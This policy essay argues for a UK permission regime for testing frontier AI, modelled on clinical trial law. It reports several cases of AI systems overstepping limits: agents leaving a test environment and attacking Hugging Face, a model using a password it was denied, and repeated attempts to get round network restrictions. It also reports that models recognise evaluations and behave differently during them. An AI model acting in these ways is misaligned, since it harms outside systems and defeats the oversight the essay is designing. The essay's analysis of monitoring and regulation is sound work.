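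In a safety case, the developer has to argue from evidence that the activity is acceptably safe, as the operators of nuclear power stations do. A list of facts would leave the reviewer to work out whether the test was safe. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests building outside assessments around claims that an evaluator can verify or disprove. A developer might claim, for example, that its training did not reward the model for working covertly against the company, or that monitors would detect such behaviour. The regulator could refuse permission if the evidence for either claim was weak.

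The application would also bring together information that a thief or a competitor would want. Charnock and colleagues accept that disclosure carries risks and consider how to reduce them. The reviewer could, for example, read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises. Developers have already shared a good deal. For its study of internal agents in early 2026, METR obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' unedited reasoning.

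### Whether present tests could support a decision

A frontier model can often tell a test from real use and may behave differently as a result. Animal toxicology studies don't have this problem, because a rat cannot work out what the study is for and hide a drug's toxic effects.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. The researchers, two of whom work at AISI, collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model to say which was which. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest, which suggests that the problem is growing.

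These scores measure how well models can recognise a test when asked, but a model at work may never consider the question. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models in its tests very rarely wrote that they might be under evaluation. But a model can recognise a test without saying so. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of activity inside a Claude model that showed signs of recognition in about 26 per cent of one set of coding problems and 16 per cent of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations.

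A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to a regulator only if it changes the model's behaviour, and some evidence suggests that it can. When Anthropic's researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested, the model became more likely to misbehave in some cases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several similar experiments and reports that the size and even the direction of the effect vary between models. Li and colleagues note that a model might also behave worse in a test because it believes its actions there have no real consequences. A reviewer therefore cannot correct for recognition by assuming that models always behave slightly better in tests than they otherwise would.

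Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. In April 2025 METR had relatively little time to examine OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models before their release, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, and said that testing capabilities before release was "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". The wording of a question can also affect the result. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions, chosen because it worked well on one model, understated some other models' ability to recognise tests.

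More time and better access help evaluators, but don't always produce a clear answer. Anthropic supplied a private version of its report and a large amount of unpublished data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. If a law had required permission once a model crossed that threshold, the developer and the regulator could have spent months arguing about whether the requirement applied.

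### Harms with no known probabilities

Carpenter and Ezell see this lack of established warning signs as perhaps the greatest obstacle to approving AI the way regulators approve drugs. Doctors know that drugs can damage the liver, how to detect the damage early and roughly how often it leads to a transplant or death. No comparable record exists for the worst harms AI might cause, so a regulator may be able to describe a disaster but not estimate its likelihood. It may also fail to imagine some disasters. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that American authorities ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

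*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds no stable scientific consensus to build on. That lack of consensus is a strong objection to any permission that certifies a model as safe. It is a weaker objection to permission to test, because the MHRA also approves a drug's first human trial without prior human data and relies on low doses and small groups to limit harm.

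A reviewer of AI could similarly ask what the model could access if it behaved as badly as possible, how quickly staff would notice and whether they could undo the damage. The answers depend more on the test environment than on how the model tends to behave, so inspectors can check many of them directly. Carpenter and Ezell warn that an imagined catastrophe should not automatically justify the strictest response, because an inventive enough reviewer could then block anything.

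*The Evaluation Differential* recommends limiting the conclusions drawn from tests to the conditions in which the model was observed. This suits a testing permission well, because the regulator can approve only those conditions. Current tests could support a decision to let 50 people use a model on closely monitored work, but they could not show that it would be safe for a whole company to use.

### What could stand in for a dose

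AI use has no unit like the milligram, which is the same amount of a drug in every hospital. One run of a model might produce a short answer to a question or involve a week's work with the passwords to a company's servers.

The total computation used to run the model is the most precise substitute, since a data centre can meter it. Agent-hours are easier to understand. 100 agents working for eight hours make 800 agent-hours, while 10,000 agents working for three days make 720,000, or 900 times as many. Both figures measure how much the model does but not how much damage it could do, since a million agent-hours of sorting spreadsheets may be safer than one agent-hour controlling a power station.

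A permission would need to limit how much the model is used and how far its reach extends. Reach covers the networks, accounts, tools and people the model can affect, as well as the safeguards in force. A developer could begin with the least access that would produce useful evidence, much as a cautious trial sponsor chooses a first dose.

The spreading risks that Carpenter and Ezell describe are a further complication. One volunteer's dose normally has no effect on the next volunteer, but agents can pass on what they have found, as they did in AISI's test. The limit should therefore cover how many agents run at once and whether they can communicate. The developer should also clear away whatever one group of agents leaves behind before starting another.

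### Stages of widening access

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing models for hidden aims before internal use, then giving staff different levels of access according to need. A permission could make these access levels compulsory.

| Stage | Use allowed | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed tests | Named testers, no internet, a limit on agent-hours | The barriers held, and staff could follow what the agents did |
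| First internal use | A small group doing work that is easy to undo | No serious incident in a set number of sessions |
| Wider internal use | More staff and more important systems, in steps | Monitors catch problems soon enough to prevent damage |
| Outside testers and pilots | Selected outsiders, on systems whose owners have agreed | None, because any public release would be a separate decision |

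Some outside red-teamers could join during the sealed tests, provided they worked behind the same barriers.

Simple arithmetic shows why the size of each step matters. Suppose that each session with the model has the same small chance *p* of a serious incident, independently of the others. The chance of getting through *n* sessions without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent once *p* is more than about 3 ÷ *n*. So after a clean record:

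highest plausible incident rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of sessions so far

After 1,000 sessions without an incident, the incident rate could still be as high as one in 333. If the next stage has three times as many sessions, the developer should be prepared for up to nine incidents. If the whole company starts using the model at once and the next stage has a thousand times as many sessions, the developer should be prepared for up to 3,000. A longer clean record does not change these numbers if the next stage grows in proportion.

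The calculation underestimates the risk when agents help one another, or when the model behaves better because it detects monitoring. Stages also protect only against harms that start small. They would be little help if the first serious incident were a catastrophe, so the regulator would have to keep the most dangerous abilities behind barriers at every stage.

The regulator should insist on seeing the evidence before each step. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of companies that had promised further research on drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments.

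### Which changes would need fresh approval

A sponsor can describe a molecule once, but a developer may retrain its model every week. Carpenter and Ezell note that a model's risks also change when someone adjusts its weights or builds it into new software, which makes it hard to say when the model has become a new product.

An AI testing permission may work best if it covers an activity instead of a product. It would describe the uses, tools and safeguards the regulator has accepted. The developer could change the model within those limits as long as the model kept passing an agreed set of tests, but would need fresh approval to add an important tool, remove a safeguard or exceed the limit on use.

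To stop small changes from adding up unnoticed, the law could require the developer to compare every version with the one the regulator last approved. It could also list the changes that count as major, instead of largely letting developers decide, as the European code does.

### Who would decide

AISI has the expertise, but developers might withdraw the access they now give it voluntarily if it could also refuse them permission. It runs dangerous tests of its own, and after its failure in July it could hardly be the only body judging them.

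A new regulator would avoid this conflict and could have legal powers from the start, but it would compete with AISI and the developers for the same few experts. Close supervision takes a lot of people. Carpenter and Ezell report that American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, though an AI regulator would need far fewer because only a handful of companies train frontier models.

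The developers have recently created a third possibility by inviting outside assessors to work inside their companies. GovAI recommends this arrangement, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also supports it.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information from their reports, but according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), it cannot veto their conclusions.

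OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and covers four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to escape control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will examine a large training run, and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

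The terms at OpenAI are tighter than at Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from many safety researchers.

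Critics doubt that such assessors can restrain the companies they assess at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR does not accept payment for its assessments, though the companies give it free use of their models.

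The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets a higher standard. Under its conditions, evaluators should have no other significant business with the company, and their payment should not depend on what they find. The letter also calls for several evaluator organisations at each company, so that the public can see where they disagree.

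Gyges is right about authority. If METR had watched OpenAI restart its tests on 7 July, it could have objected and later published its objection, but it could not have stopped the restart. But on-site assessors might have connected the warnings that OpenAI's separate teams had missed. They would be most useful as the regulator's inspectors. The regulator would choose them and pay them from developers' fees. AISI would advise on the science, and the regulator would decide. AISI would also have to apply to the regulator.

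Carpenter and Ezell add that a veto gives drug companies good reason to behave well, because the same regulator will judge their next product. A frontier developer would have at least as strong a reason, since it needs a new model every few months.

### How long a decision could take

Apollo spent four months at OpenAI and Transluce spent six weeks, which suggests that a thorough assessment would take longer than the MHRA's 30 days, and far longer than the 24 hours Anthropic allowed for Mythos Preview. A very short deadline would leave assessors as rushed as METR was when it tested o3.

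The regulator can gain time by starting its review early. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that frontier training runs are long, expensive and carefully planned. The regulator could examine the test environment, monitoring and emergency plans during training, leaving only the new results for the end.

Legislators must also decide what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Automatic approval, as under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, would favour the most complicated applications, which are the most likely to run late. Automatic refusal would give a slow regulator no reason to hurry. A reasonable compromise would be to treat a missed deadline as approval only when a developer is repeating a sealed test that the regulator has approved before.

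### Reporting incidents and stopping a test

A trial sponsor has seven days to report a fatal reaction. That would be far too long for AI, since the attack on Hugging Face took only three days. Developers should report within 24 hours if a model reaches a system or person outside the approved test, and should immediately warn whoever is affected. Developers should also report near misses, such as the messages OpenAI's agents exchanged in May.

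This could produce many reports. At the rate Anthropic recorded for Mythos Preview, 300,000 training episodes would include about 150 attempts to get round network restrictions. Developers could report a weekly total of failed attempts and describe only the successful ones individually. Kwon and Casper add that incident reports don't cover normal operations, so developers should also keep records that inspectors can examine at any time.

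Staff on duty must be able to stop a test without asking a manager, and the regulator must be able to stop it if staff don't. Stopping a test is easier than in medicine because staff can shut down every run, but the harm may continue if agents have already left software or accounts elsewhere.

A stop order would be disruptive once a company depends on a model for its daily work. The regulator could limit the disruption by suspending only the dangerous part, such as access to the internet, just as the MHRA can now halt one group in a trial. As in medicine, the developer should need approval to restart.

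These duties need to be enforced with penalties. Kwon and Casper suggest fines that rise with a company's revenue, a ban on releasing products until the company complies internally, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what a model can do. They also want protection for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to reveal a breach.

### A model that never leaves the company

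Suppose a developer in London trains a model to help its own researchers and does not plan to sell it. The regulator would have seven days to decide on sealed tests and restarts, 14 days on major changes and 30 days on new kinds of use.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Training begins, and the developer registers the model | None |
| 1 March | The developer applies to let the model practise with tools and to run sealed tests | None, as basic training continues |
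| 8 March | The regulator approves, provided that staff watch the tests overnight and set a time limit on tasks no model has solved | None |
| 22 March | Training ends, and four weeks of sealed tests begin | 28 days of tests |
| 1 April | Agents that should be working alone exchange messages, so staff stop the tests and report it | |
| 13 April | The regulator approves a restart, a week after the developer submits its repairs | 12 days |
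| 4 May | With the tests complete, the developer applies for internal use | 3 days of preparation |
| 3 June | The regulator approves a small start, with use tripling each week | 30 days |
| 30 June | The model uses a password that the developer had withheld, so use drops back to the previous week's level | |
| 26 July | The regulator approves a retrained version, two weeks after the developer applies | 26 days without growth |
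| 2 August | The developer applies to let the model change the code that trains its successor | |
| 1 September | The regulator decides | 30 days |

The researchers first use the model 73 days after training ends. Without the law, they might have had it after one day. The law doesn't cause all of the delay, because a careful developer would run some of the tests anyway. The developer could also save several weeks by preparing the second application during the tests. Even so, ten weeks is a serious delay for a company whose rivals are using their own models to build better ones.

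The company gets earlier warning of the password problem by allowing 1,000 sessions in the week of 7 June, then 3,000, 9,000 and 27,000 over the following three weeks. If the model misuses a password in one session in 10,000, those 40,000 sessions would produce four cases on average, with about a 98 per cent chance of at least one. If the whole company had started at 243,000 sessions a week, the developer could have expected about 24 cases in the first week.

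The regulator makes five decisions about this model, none of which a release permission would have covered. The last is the most difficult because a fault that the model introduced into its successor might not show up for months, and the sealed tests and clean sessions would provide little evidence about that risk. The regulator could let the model propose changes to the training code but require a person to check each one. That would be safer, but the developer would lose much of the speed it wanted from the model.

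## The UK dispute over cost, foreign developers and legal powers

In early December 2026, no British law required the London developer in that example to make any of the applications. The government had a cyber security bill before Parliament that might give it some power over AI companies, and a committee of MPs wanted it to go much further. The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, thought compulsory testing could make the country lose access to the best models, most of which come from abroad.

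### The law that Labour promised

The governing Labour Party once proposed a measure quite close to a testing permission. In February 2024, when Labour was in opposition, its technology spokesman Peter Kyle said a Labour government would replace voluntary testing agreements with a statutory code. Developers would have to tell the government if they planned to build a model above a certain level of capability. They would also have to test the model under independent oversight and share the results. The duty to notify would have applied even to models that developers never meant to sell, but it would not have required them to wait for an answer.

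Labour won the general election that July with a manifesto promising binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, mentioned the idea but listed no AI bill. In November 2024 Kyle, by then technology secretary, said a bill in 2025 would make the voluntary agreements binding. Two years later ministers had not introduced it.

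Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said at Labour's conference in autumn 2026 that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. Narayan argued that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told the news site Tech Policy Press that this overstated the law. Copyright owners may sue a developer that copies their material without a licence, but no rule forbids the developer to train a model. Copyright law also does not cover what agents do to other people's computers during a test.

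By 12 October Narayan sounded readier to act. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech at Imperial College London, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", though he added that no country could deal with these challenges alone. He also said developers should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Following that advice would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July, because most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

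### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Ministers chose to work through a bill they had already introduced. It reached the Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The bill updates regulations that require operators of essential services, such as energy and water companies, to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. It also lets regulators designate "critical suppliers" to those services and impose security duties on them. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) is the original text, before the government added a clause on AI.

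Pressure to add one grew after the summer's incidents. In early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security, as Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. Members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, which Kelly (2026) discusses in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

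The Labour MP Alex Sobel had drafted a version for the Commons, *Alex Sobel's amendment*, which would allow regulations giving ministers "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems used there, in an AI security or operational emergency. Requiring an emergency sets a much higher threshold than the MHRA has to meet, because the agency can suspend a trial when information raises doubts about the trial's safety. The powers would also be hard to use against a model running in a foreign data centre.

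On 12 October the government said it was considering changes of its own. Its written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), mentions ways to identify and report near misses, reduce AI risks that spread between organisations and learn from incidents. It also says officials were planning how the state should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Reports of near misses could be valuable, since OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages in May, weeks before the attack.

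The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment was meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. More detailed regulations would follow after consultation with industry.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause far more broadly and objects to it. She says it would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them test their own models, with sanctions for refusing. On her reading, a foreign developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre uses its AI model or builds on one whose weights it has made public.

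That route would cover most leading developers in practice because their models are widely used, but it requires a product that somebody in Britain depends on. OpenAI supplied its research model to nobody, so that model alone would not bring the company under the route. A regulator might still reach such a model if ChatGPT made OpenAI a critical supplier and the later regulations covered the company's security as a whole. Ministers would have to decide whether to include that wider coverage when they wrote the regulations.

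So the clause could lead to compulsory testing, perhaps including some before release, but it would not by itself require any developer to run a test. Neither the government nor Smith suggests that developers would need approval under it before starting a test. The clause is more like the MHRA's powers to inspect and demand changes than its power to authorise.

Parliament had little time to consider any of this. The bill was already in the Lords, at what Smith calls the final substantive stage for amendments, and she expected Monday 26 October to be the only real opportunity to examine the clause. MPs must also agree to any clause the government adds in the Lords before the bill can become law. Smith's complaint about scrutiny should seem reasonable even to someone who supports the powers, because a clause this short leaves most of the important choices to regulations, which Parliament can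 normally accept or reject but not amend.

### What the Commons committee found

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on 18 November. The Labour MP Liam Byrne chairs the committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members. The report identifies ten gaps in British AI law and makes recommendations on each. Most of these gaps have a counterpart in the law on medicine trials.

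| Gap in UK law on frontier AI | What medicines law provides |
|---|---|
| No legal power to obtain access to models | A sponsor must apply before it can start a trial |
| No independent check on safety claims | The MHRA and an ethics committee examine the sponsor's evidence |
| Weak controls on internal deployment, training and containment | The sponsor must follow a protocol approved in advance |
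| No safety evidence required before release | A company needs a marketing authorisation to sell a medicine |
| No compulsory reporting of incidents | Sponsors have 7 or 15 days to report unexpected serious reactions |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | The MHRA can suspend or end a trial |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Every trial must have insurance or indemnity |

The remaining gaps concern the definition of acceptable risk, safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, and protection for whistleblowers.

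The Committee calls for containment to be "enforceable" when developers deploy models internally. This could mean a legal standard, with inspections and court penalties for developers who break it, or an approval that developers must obtain before they switch a model on. British workplace safety law mostly relies on standards, while clinical trial law requires approval in advance.

A standard is quicker than prior approval because nobody has to wait for a decision, but it relies on the developer to judge correctly whether its own test environment is safe. OpenAI believed its environment was sealed, and AISI thought open internet access was an acceptable risk. Both might have believed they were meeting the standard until they broke it. Prior approval at least requires a second opinion, although the reviewers of the Northwick Park trial missed the danger.

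The power to stop is similarly ambiguous. The Committee describes the gap as a lack of powers to restrict or halt "deployment". If that word includes a company's own use of its model, a regulator with such a power could have ordered OpenAI to stop on 7 July, but only if it knew what was happening. The power therefore also depends on closing the gaps in access and incident reporting.

The Committee wants ministers to combine five approaches: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is the most serious alternative to a testing permission. It would cover every model at every stage without requiring an application, and it would hold a company responsible if its agents broke into someone else's servers. Its weakness is that it would mainly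 be enforced after something had gone wrong. That may be enough for stolen data, for which a company can pay compensation, but not for a catastrophe.

In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found the law on AI "patchy and confused" and said developers had too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their models. The sponsor of a medicine trial cannot do this, even if a hospital runs the trial. A testing permission for AI would similarly have to name one responsible company, and the developer is the obvious candidate because it knows most about the model.

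The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, argued in December 2023 for oversight modelled on the US medicines regulator. Developers would have to show that a model was safe enough to pass a series of approval points. The burden of proof would fall on the company that wants to proceed, as it does in clinical trial law.

### The spy chief and the Business Secretary

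On 5 December, the case for compulsory checks gained an unexpected supporter in Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6. She told a conference in Qatar that AI might speed up access to chemical and biological weapons and help attackers disable essential services. She called these risks "potentially catastrophic" (CBS News, *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*, 2026). She asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai", in the words of *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026), to open their models to independent testers before release. One of her reasons was that nobody can recall a model after releasing it.

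Metreweli compared this with the safety checks on aircraft and medicines, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). She also pointed out that companies and governments spend more than £2 trillion a year on AI worldwide, while AISI receives £80 million, or about £1 for every £25,000.

Her comparison with medicines covers only the later of the two permissions. If developers everywhere adopted her proposal, more outsiders would handle powerful models before release. AISI's failure in July happened during this kind of independent testing, so the testers would need supervision as well as access, but that is no reason to reject her proposal.

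Reynolds answered in a BBC interview the next day. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he opposed any legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release, calling it counter-productive. He said Britain risked losing access to the models if it took a legal step. He saw much of the race as a contest between the United States and China, and thought that having rules but no companies to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. IBTimes UK's *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law* (2026) gives the same account of his position. On the same programme, the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn called for a pause in AI training.

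Ministers hoped to agree common safeguards with other countries during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover technical standards, transparency and independent verification. Business Quarter notes that Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, had not ruled out introducing protections at home before the talks finish.

The government's position is still awkward. In October it asked Parliament for a clause that, if Smith is right, would let it make foreign developers test their models. In December a senior minister said that a legal duty to test would drive those developers away. These positions are consistent if ministers want to hold the power in reserve and don't intend to use it soon. But developers would have to consider that power when deciding whether to offer their next model in Britain, so it may deter some of them even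 if it is never used to improve safety.

### What British law could reach

Reynolds's objection is partly about where developers are based. The Committee itself accepts that most of the best models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction.

Trial law has the same limit. A sponsor needs the MHRA's authorisation for a trial in Leeds, but not for a trial of the same drug in Boston, even if the sponsor is a British company. Few people would consider this a reason to leave the Leeds trial unregulated. However, many medicine trials take place in the UK, whereas developers train and test most frontier models elsewhere.

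A copyright case shows how easily activity abroad can fall outside UK law. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, partly for copying its photographs to train an image generator. By the time of the trial, as Breese explains, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK, and it dropped that part of its claim. A testing law that applied only to computers in the UK would likewise not cover tests run abroad.

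A law could instead require approval whenever someone in the UK starts or supervises a dangerous test, wherever the computers are. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American. OpenAI and Anthropic also have offices there. Smith says that Britain has no general-purpose developer of its own, which is true of ownership but overlooks a good deal of the work done in Britain.

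| Activity | What UK law could require | How a foreign developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that staff in the UK start or supervise | Approval before the test | Run the test from another office |
| Red-teaming by people in the UK | Approval, and a legal representative in the UK | Hire testers elsewhere |
| Pilots with British organisations | Approval before the organisation connects the model | Leave British organisations out |
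| Sale to British customers | Evidence that earlier tests abroad were properly contained | Withhold the product |
| Tests abroad of a model it never sells | Conditions on the company's other business in the UK | Give up that business |

The first row is stronger for public bodies than for companies. AISI cannot move to California, and its test in July was the clearest case of a dangerous AI evaluation within British jurisdiction. Parliament could require AISI to obtain outside approval for such tests tomorrow without any risk that a foreign developer would object to the burden. (Developers might even welcome it, since AISI was using their models.)

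AI developers could move their tests out of the UK much more easily than drug companies can move trials. A drug company has to find new clinics, doctors and patients, while an AI developer may only have to ask a colleague in San Francisco to start the run. A strict British rule might therefore move the tests abroad without making them safer for people in Britain, and the country would lose skilled jobs and some influence. This is a strong argument against a rule that depends only on where a test is run.

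Pilots are harder to move abroad, because the system at risk belongs to the British organisation. If a bank in Edinburgh lets an unreleased model search its network for flaws, UK law can bind the bank whatever the developer does. Most of the people who might lose their savings or data are also in the UK. A permission requirement for pilots would therefore protect the people who elect the Parliament that imposes it, as clinical trial law does.

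Medicines law suggests a way to influence tests abroad, which the debate has largely overlooked. A company that applies for a UK marketing authorisation must state that any trials it ran in other countries met ethical requirements equivalent to Britain's. The MHRA can't authorise a trial abroad, but a company that hopes to sell the drug in Britain has a reason to run the trial ethically. An AI law could ask developers to show, when they offer a model for sale, that they contained their earlier tests and reported any incident that affected people in the UK. Byrne argued more generally, in reply to Reynolds, that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

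Such a rule would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. To cover the research model, it would have to apply to everything the company tests, including models it does not sell. That is a far larger demand, and British inspectors could not check compliance without help from the company or the American government. The UK could fine a company for a false statement, but only if it found out the statement was false.

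The Computer Misuse Act 1990, a criminal law against hacking, can already apply to a person abroad who breaks into a computer in the UK. But prosecutors generally have to prove that the person knew the access was unauthorised. That would be difficult if the access resulted from carelessness, for example if staff had set up a test in good faith and an agent then left the test environment.

### Whether developers would stay away

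Even if British law can set terms for access to the market, developers may decline them. The UK is about 3 per cent of the world economy, so a developer could give up the British market and keep nearly all its revenue, while Britain would lose technology it increasingly needs.

In two pilot programmes, government departments used frontier AI to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of government code, Narayan told Parliament. Smith gives the example of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use. Researchers used OpenAI's tools to find a serious flaw in it. Attackers may have the same tools, so if British defenders receive a model three months after everyone else, attackers could spend those months finding flaws that the defenders cannot.

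Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. AISI has used that access to discover, for instance, that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours.

Britain has already lost access without passing a law, when the White House intervened in the autumn of 2026, which weakens this argument. The Committee concludes that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. Ministers can answer that negotiation worked. By 12 October AISI was evaluating the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after talks with the developers and the American government. Those talks might not have gone as well if a British regulator had been threatening fines.

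Smith cites the best available figures on how regulation affects access, from a study of frontier releases by the research centre GovAI. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the European Union. Smith attributes this to "regulatory friction".

These figures only modestly support Reynolds's argument. The UK had no testing law for frontier models, so such a law cannot have caused the 7 per cent. Data protection rules and companies' habit of launching at home first may explain some of it. The EU has the AI Act and several other laws on technology companies that Britain lacks. If those laws together account for the whole difference between the EU and the UK, they affect four in every hundred releases.

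A percentage of releases also counts a week's delay the same as a refusal to launch, and a minor update the same as the best model in the world, although these differences matter most to a defender. If the four releases include the one model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software, the loss could be serious. The figures therefore can't show that a British law would be harmless, but they do show that companies still sell the great majority of their models in a market of 450 million people that regulates them more heavily. Britain has far fewer customers, so it should expect companies to tolerate less regulation there.

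Reynolds was also arguing against a duty to test models before release, and a testing permission would work differently. If the law covered only tests and pilots in the UK, an American developer could finish a model in California and sell it to British customers on launch day without applying for permission. It would have to apply only if it wanted British staff, red-teamers or pilot partners to handle the model before then. The UK would risk losing some of that early work, perhaps including invitations to join pilots like the one for Claude Mythos Preview, but it would not risk losing the finished product.

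This narrower law would not cover most of the world's dangerous tests, including OpenAI's. Its supporters would have to defend it as protection for people exposed to British tests and as a model for other countries, though whether others would copy it is speculative. The G20 plan could reach the tests that matter most if the agreement included the United States and China, but in November President Trump told foreign leaders that the United States would "oppose any form of robust regulation".

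### What a slow regulator costs

The other objection is that permission takes time, and waiting for it recently delayed clinical trials in the UK. In 2023 the MHRA fell badly behind with trial applications after a reorganisation cut its staff. Many sponsors waited much longer than 30 days for a first answer. Hospitals had staff ready for trials they could not open, and patients who hoped to join had to wait or missed the chance to take part.

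The MHRA moved staff onto the backlog and by that autumn had cleared it and returned to the legal deadlines. The agency was also only one reason for Britain's difficulties with trials. According to the pharmaceutical industry's trade association, recruitment to industry trials had already fallen by 44 per cent between 2017–18 and 2021–22, a period that included the pandemic. Still, companies choose where to run a trial years ahead, so a regulator that has missed its deadlines once may lose trials long after it has caught up.

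A queue can grow quickly from a small shortage of staff. Suppose that an AI regulator receives ten applications a month and can decide eight. After a year it has 24 applications waiting, and

waiting time for a new application = 24 waiting ÷ 8 decided per month = 3 months

A three-month wait is a nuisance for a drug that takes ten years to develop. In that time, a frontier developer may have replaced its model and no longer need the tests approved. It might also have moved the work abroad.

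Delay could also postpone the benefits of AI. The Committee cites estimates by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity. At the top of that range, the economy would produce an extra £38 billion in the first year, twice that in the second, and so on. If a permission held back all of this by ten weeks, as in the London example, output would be lower by

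£38 billion × 10 ÷ 52 ≈ £7 billion a year

The £7 billion estimate assumes that every British gain from AI depends on models that would be delayed until they received British approval. Most of the models come from abroad and would not be delayed, so the real cost to the economy would be a small fraction of that figure. The cost to a London developer that fell ten weeks behind its rivals could still be severe.

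By contrast, the Committee says that people and businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust, and that the recent incidents have damaged their trust. A permission that prevented the next incident might therefore speed up adoption more than it slowed testing. This is plausible, and aviation is an encouraging precedent, but the Committee's summary includes no estimate of how much trust a testing law would create. People may not distinguish between a model that a regulator has allowed a company to test and one that nobody has checked.

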